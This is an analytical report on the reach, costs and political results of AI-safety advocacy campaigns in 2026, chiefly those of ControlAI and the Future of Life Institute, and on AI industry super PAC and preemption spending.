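Between January and the spring, the number of messages rose by about a quarter, while the number of people who had written stayed at "over 30,000". Much of the increase probably came from people writing again. Each person had sent almost seven messages on average, although an American who writes once to both senators and a representative sends three. Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, advertises 140,000 messages sent "along with ControlAI". The 200,000 total probably includes these, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

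The plan puts ControlAI's current reach at about 200 million impressions, including unpaid ones, but doesn't give the period they cover. That is one subscriber for every 1,100 impressions and one person writing to a lawmaker for every 6,700. If viewers saw the message ten times on average, it reached 20 million people, and about one in 670 of them wrote to a lawmaker. ControlAI has not published how many of its subscribers came from ads rather than from videos, news stories or friends.

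When ControlAI emails its 180,000 subscribers to ask them to message lawmakers, about 2%, or 3,600 people, respond. A Business Wire press release about VoterVoice, which sells software to advocacy groups, gives an average action rate of 6.9% for advocacy emails in 2024. VoterVoice may define an action more loosely. Its clients may also be writing to their own members, who have more reason to respond than people who signed up after seeing an ad.

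ControlAI has not published its ad spending, but the prices in its plan suggest a rough upper limit. At $3 to $23 per thousand impressions, 200 million impressions would cost between $600,000 and $4.6 million, or $1.8 million at the plan's YouTube average of $9. ControlAI probably paid less than this for ad space because some of the impressions were free, though production costs and fees to video creators would be extra. Its American organization is a 501(c)(4), so its ads can openly ask viewers to write to Congress about a ban. The American organization's tax returns should eventually give a better figure, since Form 990 has a line for advertising and promotion.

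### The $50 million plan

Miotti and colleagues would spend $16 million of the $50 million on ad space. They would also hire about six people to run the ads and about 18 to brief members of Congress, and would expand in the other G7 countries. They call the total very rough and say it could be from $30 million to $80 million.

At $23 per thousand impressions, $16 million buys 696 million impressions, and at $3 it buys 5.3 billion, which matches the plan's range of 700 million to 5.3 billion. At the average price of $9, it buys 1.8 billion, close to the plan's estimate of 2 billion in the United States.

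They conclude from this that every American adult would see the ads at least three times, since 800 million impressions is 3.0 for each of about 267 million adults. The bottom of their range gives 2.6 impressions per adult, so "at least" is slightly too strong.

The US share of the money matters more. In a footnote, Miotti and colleagues assume that 60% of ad spending will go to the United States, but they do not make clear whether the $16 million is the American share or the worldwide total. If it is the total, American ads get $9.6 million, which buys between 417 million and 3.2 billion impressions, or 1.6 to 12 per adult. If it is the American share, the worldwide total is about $27 million, more than half the budget.

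Miotti and colleagues think people need to see a message 7 to 10 times to remember it, so three views per adult would not be enough. They would instead concentrate the same 800 million impressions on a smaller group, which could reach 10% of adults 30 times or 5% of them 60 times. They expect each extra showing to remain useful even after hundreds, but acknowledge that academic research doesn't support this. If they are wrong, it would be better to show the ads ten times to each of 80 million people, about 30% of adults.

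The plan describes 2 billion ad impressions as ten times the current 200 million, but the current figure includes unpaid reach and the planned one does not. If half of the 200 million were paid, for example, ControlAI would have to increase its paid impressions twentyfold.

Miotti and colleagues also expect the email list to reach 2 million supporters within a year. That is close to the 1.8 million subscribers that 2 billion new impressions would produce at the current rate of one per 1,100. But the rate will probably fall, because the people who are easiest to persuade tend to join first, and some current subscribers came from unpaid coverage.

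If 2% of 2 million subscribers responded, 40,000 people would send messages after each appeal. Miotti and colleagues say they can safely assume that the rate won't fall by as much as a factor of ten. If it fell nearly that far, to about 0.2%, only about 4,000 people would respond, hardly more than today, from a list eleven times as long. The drop will probably be smaller, but the plan depends heavily on that.

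ControlAI puts the chance of achieving an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, and says in a footnote that these probabilities come mostly from "gut feeling". It also lists six barriers, including keeping a good internal culture during rapid growth, making extinction risk a top-ten political issue in the United States and two or three other major countries, and getting the United States and China to join the ban or deterring those that stay out. If all six must be overcome and the chances are independent, an overall 10% requires an average of 68% for each. With a 25% chance on the last barrier, the other five would need to average 83%. Success on one barrier may make the next easier, which would raise the odds, but 10% still looks optimistic for a group that has not yet won a vote on a ban in any legislature.

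### Payments to video creators

ControlAI also pays online creators to reach people beyond its own channels' audience. According to The Washington Post's April 2026 report on "AI doom influencers," the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had together drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, whereas a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Post also reported 1.8 million views for a ControlAI-sponsored episode of SciShow, a popular science program from the YouTube star Hank Green.

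By January 2026, ControlAI had worked with creators on 14 videos. According to Miotti, these creators had more than 20 million subscribers in total, but many people subscribe to several channels and few watch every video. Some of the collaborations were free, and ControlAI has not disclosed what it paid for the others.

A sponsor benefits from the audience's trust in a presenter who may not share its views. Green told the Post that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he took the other side seriously and wanted viewers to hear a variety of opinions. He has evidently heard the argument and remains unconvinced, which is a small counterexample to the theory that awareness is the main problem. He has also interviewed Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without sponsorship, so his interest in the subject doesn't depend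 on ControlAI's money.

Other groups have similar programs. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator that planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60% of their output in that time was about AI's effects on society.

Competition for attention can also push video makers toward the most frightening wording. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, said that a video about an Anthropic experiment did badly until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. He had found a basis for the new word in Anthropic's paper. One of ControlAI's collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which fits poorly with the group's advice to "just tell the truth".

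Critics think frightening messages do harm. Chris Lehane of OpenAI and other industry figures blamed "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the Post did not report any link to a sponsored video. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, argued instead that money on both sides had polarized the field and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

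In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch tried to measure what AI safety channels achieve per dollar. They multiplied each channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watched. They adjusted the result for how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message and how far they themselves agreed with that message. By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar.

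Chen and Abramovitch estimated that a dollar spent on promoting existing YouTube videos buys about 8 minutes of viewing. A Super Bowl ad buys about the same, since $8 million reaches 120 million people for 30 seconds. These figures are unadjusted, so part of the channels' advantage comes from the weights they chose. They gave the Super Bowl's mostly American audience a weight of 3, which raised the ad's score to 24.

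The estimates are also sensitive to errors in the data. In the comments, one creator said that Chen and Abramovitch had undercounted the minutes for his short videos and used three times the correct cost. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389, above the range for good channels.

Chen and Abramovitch did not rate ControlAI's sponsorships, but their price for ads, 8 minutes of viewing per dollar, gives a rough standard. At that price, the paid collaboration's 1.6 million views would be worth $200,000 if each included one minute of ControlAI's message. If ControlAI paid less than that, it got a better price than ordinary ads, and it probably also gained from the presenter's credibility. The value would be lower if some viewers skipped the message.

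A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. ControlAI could test this better than most groups because its forms already count messages to lawmakers. If it gave each video its own link, it could compare videos with ordinary ads by the cost of getting one person to write to a lawmaker.

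Messages can also spread widely without paid advertising. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), about half of ControlAI's reported 200 million impressions. But nobody can plan for a post to spread that widely. Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and a resignation post by Mrinank Sharma, also of Anthropic, drew about 1 million in February 2026.

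### Who persuaded the British politicians

ControlAI's clearest results are in Britain. By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

The statement repeats the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence about extinction and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", a milder demand than the campaign's call for a ban. ControlAI uses the statement as an intermediate goal, something to ask for at the end of a first meeting.

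The difference matters because some signatories may want much less than ControlAI does. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign. She defined success as serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". ControlAI warns against such half-measures in its plan.

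In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Sobel supports ControlAI, which had been looking for an MP to introduce its own draft bill, but it isn't clear whether his proposal came from that draft.

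Most of the signatures on the statement seem to have come from meetings. ControlAI's three or so British policy advisers started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026. lgonza and a co-author report that 48.5% of the politicians who were briefed, and had not already backed the campaign, went on to sign. If 160 meetings were each with a different politician from this group, the briefings produced about 78 signatures.

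Constituents' emails produced far fewer signatures than briefings did. ControlAI's subscribers in Britain, about a quarter of its total, had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026. The assessment attributes 5 to 10 signatures to these emails alone, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for about every two meetings. The remaining 37 to 42 signatures are harder to explain. Some politicians signed by email or before a meeting had begun, perhaps because a colleague had already signed. Some meetings may have included several politicians, in which case briefings account for more than 78 signatures.

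The assessment is not independent. Members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, wrote it partly with data from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. Its low figure for emails is still fairly credible, because Torchbearer promotes emailing lawmakers and would benefit from a higher one. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI attributes its British support "in part" to thousands of messages from the public. That is consistent with 5 to 10 signatures, but just below that line ControlAI asks visitors to click a button and send another message.

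Ads can account for only some of those 5 to 10 signatures, since ControlAI also finds subscribers in other ways. Ads might still have helped indirectly, for instance by making politicians more willing to accept a meeting. ControlAI could test this by running ads in randomly chosen constituencies before asking every MP for a meeting, but it has not published such a test.

In the other countries, too, lawmakers' support has tracked ControlAI's meetings more closely than the messages constituents sent. A single employee in Canada with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and the Canadian Parliament held hearings on AI risk. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers have since backed the campaign. Constituents' emails apparently played little part there, since ControlAI's message totals cover only the United States and Britain. Americans have sent around 190,000 messages, but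 ControlAI reports no comparable list of American lawmakers who support the campaign. It had one employee briefing Congress for most of the five months before the plan, and met 18 members and the staff of more than 90 offices. This doesn't prove that messages are useless, because Congress may be harder to persuade.

lgonza and the co-author compared the speed of the British campaign with eight others and placed ControlAI at or near the top. This depends on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures. About 46 MPs signed in sixteen months, or roughly three a month. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, also gained about three MPs a month, though it took more than five years. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained 87 in a year, or about seven a month. Those two campaigns started with issues that voters already knew,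 however, and ControlAI did not.

A third comparison is less favorable to ControlAI's reliance on meetings. In Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. That campaign was backed by a coalition of more than 100 organizations and promoted a cause that most people already accepted. But it suggests that messages can matter when an MP receives hundreds of them. Spread over 650 constituencies, 10,000 emails come to about 15 per MP.

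The signatories have taken some further steps. ControlAI credits its campaign with two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, and a committee approved a third debate, in the Commons, on the risks of advanced AI. On March 18, 2026, Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report that considered superintelligence as a possible cause of such an emergency. As of early May, the Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

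The debates and the amendment are better evidence of commitment than signatures, because politicians had to spend time on them and defend the idea in public. But a debate doesn't bind the government, and backbench amendments seldom pass without its support. Even if it passed, the amendment would leave companies free to build superintelligence until an emergency occurred.

ControlAI has had much less access to ministers than the AI industry has. lgonza and a co-author found records of 530 ministerial meetings with the industry about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, apparently before Burnham became prime minister.

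### Burnham's warning to Parliament

On November 30, 2026, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction, as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, a principle he called "a line in the sand" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027.

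The warning is close to what ControlAI had been telling British politicians for two years, but no public evidence establishes that the group caused it. It may have had other causes. Burnham told the MPs that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute had said that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The attack on Hugging Face in July and Coxon's post in September may also have contributed.

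The timing doesn't establish whether ControlAI influenced Burnham's warning. In October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). The cyberattack was much closer in time to the warning than any known ControlAI briefing. But two years of meetings with ControlAI may have made MPs and officials more ready to see the attack as part of a larger danger. Burnham or his aides could say what influenced him, and official records of ministers' meetings for late 2026 may show whether ControlAI had gained more access by then.

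Burnham's principle is also weaker than ControlAI's demand for a ban. A company that believed it could control superintelligence could accept the principle and keep building, but a ban would require it to stop.

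## The Future of Life Institute's Protect What's Human campaign

The Future of Life Institute launched the Protect What's Human campaign on February 9, 2026. The campaign's television ads are about work, children and friendship, and the narration that the institute and reporters have quoted doesn't mention extinction. ControlAI takes nearly the opposite approach, and considers it a failure if its staff spend time on job losses.

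### Up to $8 million in five states

The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote that the institute "could spend up to $8 million", starting with six to seven figures in each state. Within a day, news coverage was treating that maximum as the actual cost. Combs, in *Protect what's human*, called the campaign an "$8 million advertising blitz".

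North Carolina is the only state with a published figure. The local news site Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported in late March that the institute was spending $1.2 million there on television, streaming and online ads. If the institute spent at least $100,000 (the lowest six-figure sum) in each of the other four states, the first round cost at least $1.6 million. The full cost could be between that and $8 million.

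The Future of Life Institute had apparently not published a total for the campaign by December 2026. There is no sign that it added more states, although it calls this "a national ad campaign" on its *Communications* page. If the institute reports by calendar year, its 2026 tax return may not be due until November 2027.

Even so, $1.2 million is a lot for one state. North Carolina has about 8.7 million adults. At $23 per thousand impressions, the top of the range ControlAI uses for YouTube, the money would buy 52 million impressions, or six per adult. At ControlAI's average of $9, it would buy about 15 per adult. Many North Carolinians could therefore have seen the ads 7 to 10 times, which ControlAI considers necessary. The average was probably closer to six than 15, because television tends to cost more than YouTube and some of the money may have paid for production.

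### "Hands" and "Wisdom"

The institute made two 60-second ads. They show farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, parents talking to their children, and children reading, playing guitar and riding bikes.

In "Hands", the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that people have always had tools, which made them faster and more capable but never replaced them. The narrator adds that a machine can't be proud of its work or give a boy a sense of right and wrong. The ad ends with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

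The other ad, presumably "Wisdom", is mostly questions. The narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers, coaches and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The narrator says that no machine can bring up a child and that people deserve a voice in how AI develops.

The distinction between a tool and a replacement is also central to the institute's case against superintelligence, which it sees as a system built to do everything people do. But viewers who worry about their jobs can agree with "Hands" without having heard of superintelligence.

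The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, was blunter in an interview with Cardinal & Pine. He spoke of risks "to the human race as a whole" and said there was "a year or two to get a handle on things". The institute goes further on a sign-up page with the same slogan, *Protect what's human*, where it lists extinction among the risks and writes, "We must stop the development of superhuman AI." The page seems older than the ads, since it gives Aguirre a different title, and it is unclear whether the ads sent anyone there.

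Megan Garcia, who endorsed the campaign, brought a more specific complaint. Her 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and she sued Character.AI and Google, which later settled. In the launch announcement, she said that families, teachers and doctors should care for children, "not machines designed to get more clicks for money". Lawmakers could address her complaint by regulating companion chatbots without restricting the most powerful models.

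Aguirre described the ads as a call to action, saying the public has "to demand change from the government". The demand to "regulate AI" is very general, and the quoted narration doesn't mention a bill or a lawmaker. In 2024 the institute used a newspaper ad to urge Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047.

Charities have a good tax reason to be this vague. Under the expenditure test, the highest limit on grassroots lobbying is $250,000, far below the campaign's $8 million, but an ad that only asks people to "regulate AI" probably doesn't count towards that limit.

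### Why these states, and one message for both parties

The institute said it wanted to take the debate about AI out of Washington and Silicon Valley. It also said that several of the five states were considering AI laws and that large majorities in all of them already supported regulation. By that account, the ads were meant more to get politicians to notice public opinion than to change it.

The elections were probably a reason too. Hardin complained that ordinary Americans' views were missing from "the 2026 election conversation" and promised to show where policymakers were at odds with their constituents. All five states were due to elect a senator that November, but so were most states, so this could be a coincidence. However, four of the five (all except Kentucky) were also among the eight states covered by the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, a survey of voters in political battlegrounds.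 A charity can raise an issue where candidates are competing for votes, as long as it doesn't back a candidate. The Future of Life Institute presented the campaign as an answer to the industry's super PACs, though the largest of them, Leading the Future, had raised over $75 million by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026).

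Donald Trump carried four of the five states in 2024, so an ad that appealed only to Democrats would have missed much of its audience. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, had found that Trump voters in Republican states were more likely to support candidates who protect children from AI and less likely to support candidates who wanted to stop states from regulating it. "Wisdom" fits that finding closely. "Hands" could appeal to conservatives through its patriotism and to union members through its defense of skilled work.

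In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI had tried a different way of reaching both parties, buying a six-figure campaign in the Washington area with separate ads for the left and the right, according to *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). In the ad for Fox News and Newsmax viewers, Senator Ted Cruz asks Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk answers "Likely 20 percent." The institute therefore chose its gentler tone, since advertisers could reach conservatives without avoiding the subject of extinction.

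### The bills in the five states

Iowa passed a law, Senate File 2417, that addresses one of the campaign's themes. It was the state's first law to deal directly with AI, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026). Chatbot operators must tell children that they are talking to AI, and must have a plan for responding when any user mentions suicide. Operators may not produce sexual material for minors or give minors rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 in civil penalties.

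Governor Kim Reynolds signed the bill, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. Ritland (2026), who helped draft the state's earlier legislation on sexual deepfakes, welcomed the law in *Iowa's new AI law is a start* but pointed out that it doesn't require companies to check users' ages, report serious incidents or submit to independent audits. Individuals can't sue under it either. Iowa legislators also considered but did not pass bills on the ownership of AI output and on AI in medicine.

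Garcia's story and "Wisdom" would both have given an Iowa legislator reasons to vote for this law. But legislatures across the country were considering rules for chatbots, including in states where the institute hadn't bought ads, so Iowa might well have passed the law anyway.

A Michigan bill was much closer to the institute's main concern. It would require large developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and adopt protocols against "critical risk", according to The 'Gander, a Michigan news site. The bill defines this as a risk of killing or seriously harming more than 100 people, or of causing over $100 million in damage. It covers companies that spend more than $100 million a year developing foundation models, with a second threshold of $5 million for an individual model. Recording Law's *Michigan AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* lists the bill as HB 4668, still pending in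 the 2025–2026 session.

The institute did not name the bills it had in mind in Kentucky, Maine or North Carolina, so it is hard to link the campaign to any result there. Cardinal & Pine described the ads as an attempt to convince North Carolina's lawmakers but did not connect them to a particular bill.

### What the institute has reported

The institute has not released a tracking poll or sign-up count for the campaign. It introduced the ads to subscribers on March 1, in the newsletter issue *DoW vs. Anthropic*, as a way to engage "as many Americans as we can". None of its newsletter headlines from then until November announced results.

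The institute advertised "70,000+" newsletter subscribers in both March and November, which would suggest little growth if the figure were current. But the institute may not have updated it, and people who responded to the ads may have joined a separate list, so the figure doesn't help much in judging the response to the ads.

After the midterm elections, Kleinman (2026), the institute's head of US policy, declared in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". He argued that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He didn't mention the ads or compare the five states with the rest of the country, which would be the first thing to check before crediting the ads.

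One poll allows a rough comparison for Iowa. In May and June 2026, after the ads had begun, 79% of Iowans favored working towards an international treaty to regulate large AI programs, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *CG Questionnaire Iowa Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), compared with 77% nationally in February. Support among Republicans was 80% in Iowa and 78% nationally, and among Democrats it was 82% in both.

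These figures don't show a large effect, but they can't rule one out. Iowans may have started below the national average and caught up, or opinion may have risen everywhere between February and June. The ads also didn't call for a treaty.

Repeating an earlier AI Policy Institute poll would have been a better test. That poll surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states from February 2 to 8, ending the day before the campaign began. Four of those states then got the ads (Iowa, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina), and four were not on the Future of Life Institute's list (Alaska, Georgia, Minnesota and Ohio). The pollsters could have asked the same questions again in the summer and compared how much answers changed in each group. National news about AI would have affected both groups, so its effect would largely have canceled out.

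Even that comparison would have missed a small effect. The poll's margin of error was 2.1 points for the whole sample. If the sample were split evenly into two groups and each group were surveyed twice, the margin on the difference between their changes would be about 6 points. For most ad campaigns, a much smaller effect would be a good result. And if nearly 80% of people already agree, there is little room for agreement to rise. It would be more useful to ask whether people remember the ads and whether AI affects their vote, or to count their calls to legislators.

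### Should the ads have named extinction?

The institute's approach has considerable merit. "Hands" and "Wisdom" closely fit the Seismic Foundation's finding that people worry more about jobs and relationships than about extinction. People who already fear for their jobs can support regulation without first accepting a chain of argument about future machines.

A broad message also makes it easier to work with groups with their own members and influence. A teachers' union or a church can join a campaign about children without endorsing a forecast of human extinction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the institute's Ben Cumming said that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side. Aguirre has since co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations.

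Some regulations would also help with both kinds of harm. Aguirre wants AI systems to go through outside testing before release, as drugs do, and gave the example of testing whether a chatbot increases suicidal thoughts. A regulator that could hold back a model for that reason could also be given the power to hold back one that helps people make bioweapons. Parents who demanded tests for suicide risk would then have helped to build an institution that could test for bioweapons risk too.

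ControlAI replies that people get the policy they ask for, and that a law about chatbots will satisfy someone who dislikes AI because of chatbots. Miotti and colleagues think only people who fear for human survival would insist on a ban on superintelligence despite its drawbacks.

They cite the environmental movement as a warning. In their view, it took in everyone sympathetic to the environment instead of concentrating on one problem. It became famous but has largely failed to reduce emissions, and its ties to anti-capitalist groups led it to oppose nuclear power and carbon capture, which would have helped. A "pro-human" movement could fail in the same way if, for example, its members came to care more about blocking data centers or protecting particular jobs than about dangerous models. The comparison is debatable, because environmentalists also won laws against air and water pollution,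 and a narrower movement might have been too small to win anything.

ControlAI also thinks that softening a warning makes the person giving it less believable. It believes politicians expect someone who fears "the literal annihilation of the entire human race" to do much more than sign one statement. If so, they might find a 60-second ad showing wheat fields and bicycles even harder to reconcile with that fear. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, has found that strangers in bars and airports want to hear more when he tells them "I think we might all die." This gives ControlAI's view some support, but strangers who are willing to chat with an AI researcher are not typical television viewers.

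Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* reported that Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, where the campaign was active, believed voters did care. She seemed to agree with ControlAI about what messages voters can handle.

Iowa's law protects children from chatbots but does not restrict the development of superintelligence, which is roughly what ControlAI would predict from a broad campaign. However, the law is weak evidence against the institute's ads, since nobody has established that they influenced it. ControlAI's extinction-only message hasn't produced a ban either. It persuaded many politicians in Britain, but the government still refused to impose one.

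The two groups' positions are more alike than their ads. ControlAI endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and the institute asks for a prohibition on superintelligence in its open letters. They disagree mainly about what to tell people first. The institute's approach works only if some people who respond to "Hands" later support stricter limits, and the institute has published nothing on whether they do.

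However, much of ControlAI's objection stems from the vague request at the end of the ads, not their subject. An ad could show a carpenter at work and still ask Michigan's legislators to pass HB 4668, a bill about catastrophic risk. The institute would have had to fund such an ad from its small lobbying allowance or leave it to a sister organization that can lobby without limit.

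## Advertising over federal preemption and in the 2026 elections

The Future of Life Institute presented its Protect What's Human ads, which had a budget of up to $8 million, as an answer to the AI industry's super PACs. Leading the Future, the largest industry network, spent slightly more than $8 million against Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary. AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

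### From state bills to the power of states

Some companies wanted federal preemption, a national law or order that stops states from enforcing their own AI laws, because they would otherwise have to fight bills in every state, every year. Opponents of California's SB 1047 won a veto in 2024, but the following year its author introduced another frontier AI bill, which became law. New York then adopted its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.

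Supporters of preemption usually call state laws a "patchwork". The Senate Commerce Committee used the word in June 2025, when it argued that no single state should set the rules for the whole country and that the United States risked losing its lead in AI to China. Supporters object that a company selling one model in every state might have to follow dozens of different sets of rules. Opponents answer that Congress has not written its own rules, so preemption could leave companies with almost none.

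The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The White House also pressed a Utah legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress to act, and AI legislation remained stalled there in the summer of 2026.

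Adam Kovacevich, head of the trade group Chamber of Progress, traced the industry's election spending to these state laws. He said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that investors created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic, which had supported several of the bills.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, by its own account. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White built from federal filings. Fairshake collects a fund so large that lawmakers fear it, attacks a few opponents and supports allies in both parties. Leading the Future likewise works in both parties through two super PACs, Think Big for Democratic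 races and American Mission for Republican races. In October 2026 it began running ads through a third, Building the Future, for candidates who favor data centers.

Most of the money came from four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Ron Conway, the investor who apparently lobbied against SB 1047, added $500,000.

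In April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliated groups had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its super PACs reported raising $80.8 million over the whole election cycle. The difference may be pledges or money held by its nonprofit arm.

Of that $80.8 million, the super PACs spent $37.6 million supporting or opposing candidates in 50 races and had just over $20 million left after the election. That leaves roughly $23 million for other expenses, such as staff, polling and state races (the network funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida). The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this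 broke federal disclosure rules. If so, the filings don't fully show who received the money.

Few of the election ads explained preemption. Both Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, mostly left AI out and talked about immigration, Donald Trump and health care, according to Particle.news's *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*. This makes sense if the aim is to win a seat, since a voter who likes a candidate's position on health care may help elect an opponent of state AI laws without ever hearing about those laws. But ads that leave out AI can't change what the public thinks about it, which is what MIRI and ControlAI hope their ads will do.

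The network left the policy argument to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. When the nonprofit started, a person familiar with its plans said it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. On November 24, 2025, it announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws. It planned to run television, digital and social media ads and to organize 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week, according to Newsio (2025).

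Build American AI's target was 10,000 calls to Congress, or about 19 for each member, but it hasn't reported how many people called. Supporters of SB 1047 claimed fewer than 5,000 calls in 2024, but all of them went to one governor.

By late August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash and was turning to data centers. It planned to spend millions of dollars defending them, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an August survey in which 61% of American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up sharply since March. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Build American AI has not published its total spending on ads.

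Building America's Future, which supports Trump, also ran a 30-second television ad for a uniform federal standard. The ad argued that leaving AI to the states would let Democrats shape the rules and would help China, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced a $100 million campaign for Trump's AI agenda, which includes stopping state AI safety laws (MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*). Both efforts addressed Trump's supporters, which may be because Republicans were split over preemption.

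### Public First and Anthropic's money

Groups that opposed preemption had much less money in 2025. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, lobbied against it. Any issue ads they bought about it would not appear in FEC records. The Alliance for Secure AI ran its six-figure campaign in Washington in June 2025, while senators were considering the ban on state laws, but its best-known ad was about killer robots. Lawmakers who saw it might have become more worried about AI without connecting that worry to the vote.

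The largest spender on this side is the Public First network. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, founded it to counter Leading the Future. Carson had already helped start Americans for Responsible Innovation. Their 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First, which works with both parties.

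On June 30, 2026, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Its super PACs had spent $23.3 million in 14 races by October 22, including $13.2 million to support Bores, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The next largest sums were $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican.

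Public First Action also buys issue ads. In one, it told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Such an ad can help a candidate, but tax law doesn't necessarily treat it as election activity because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

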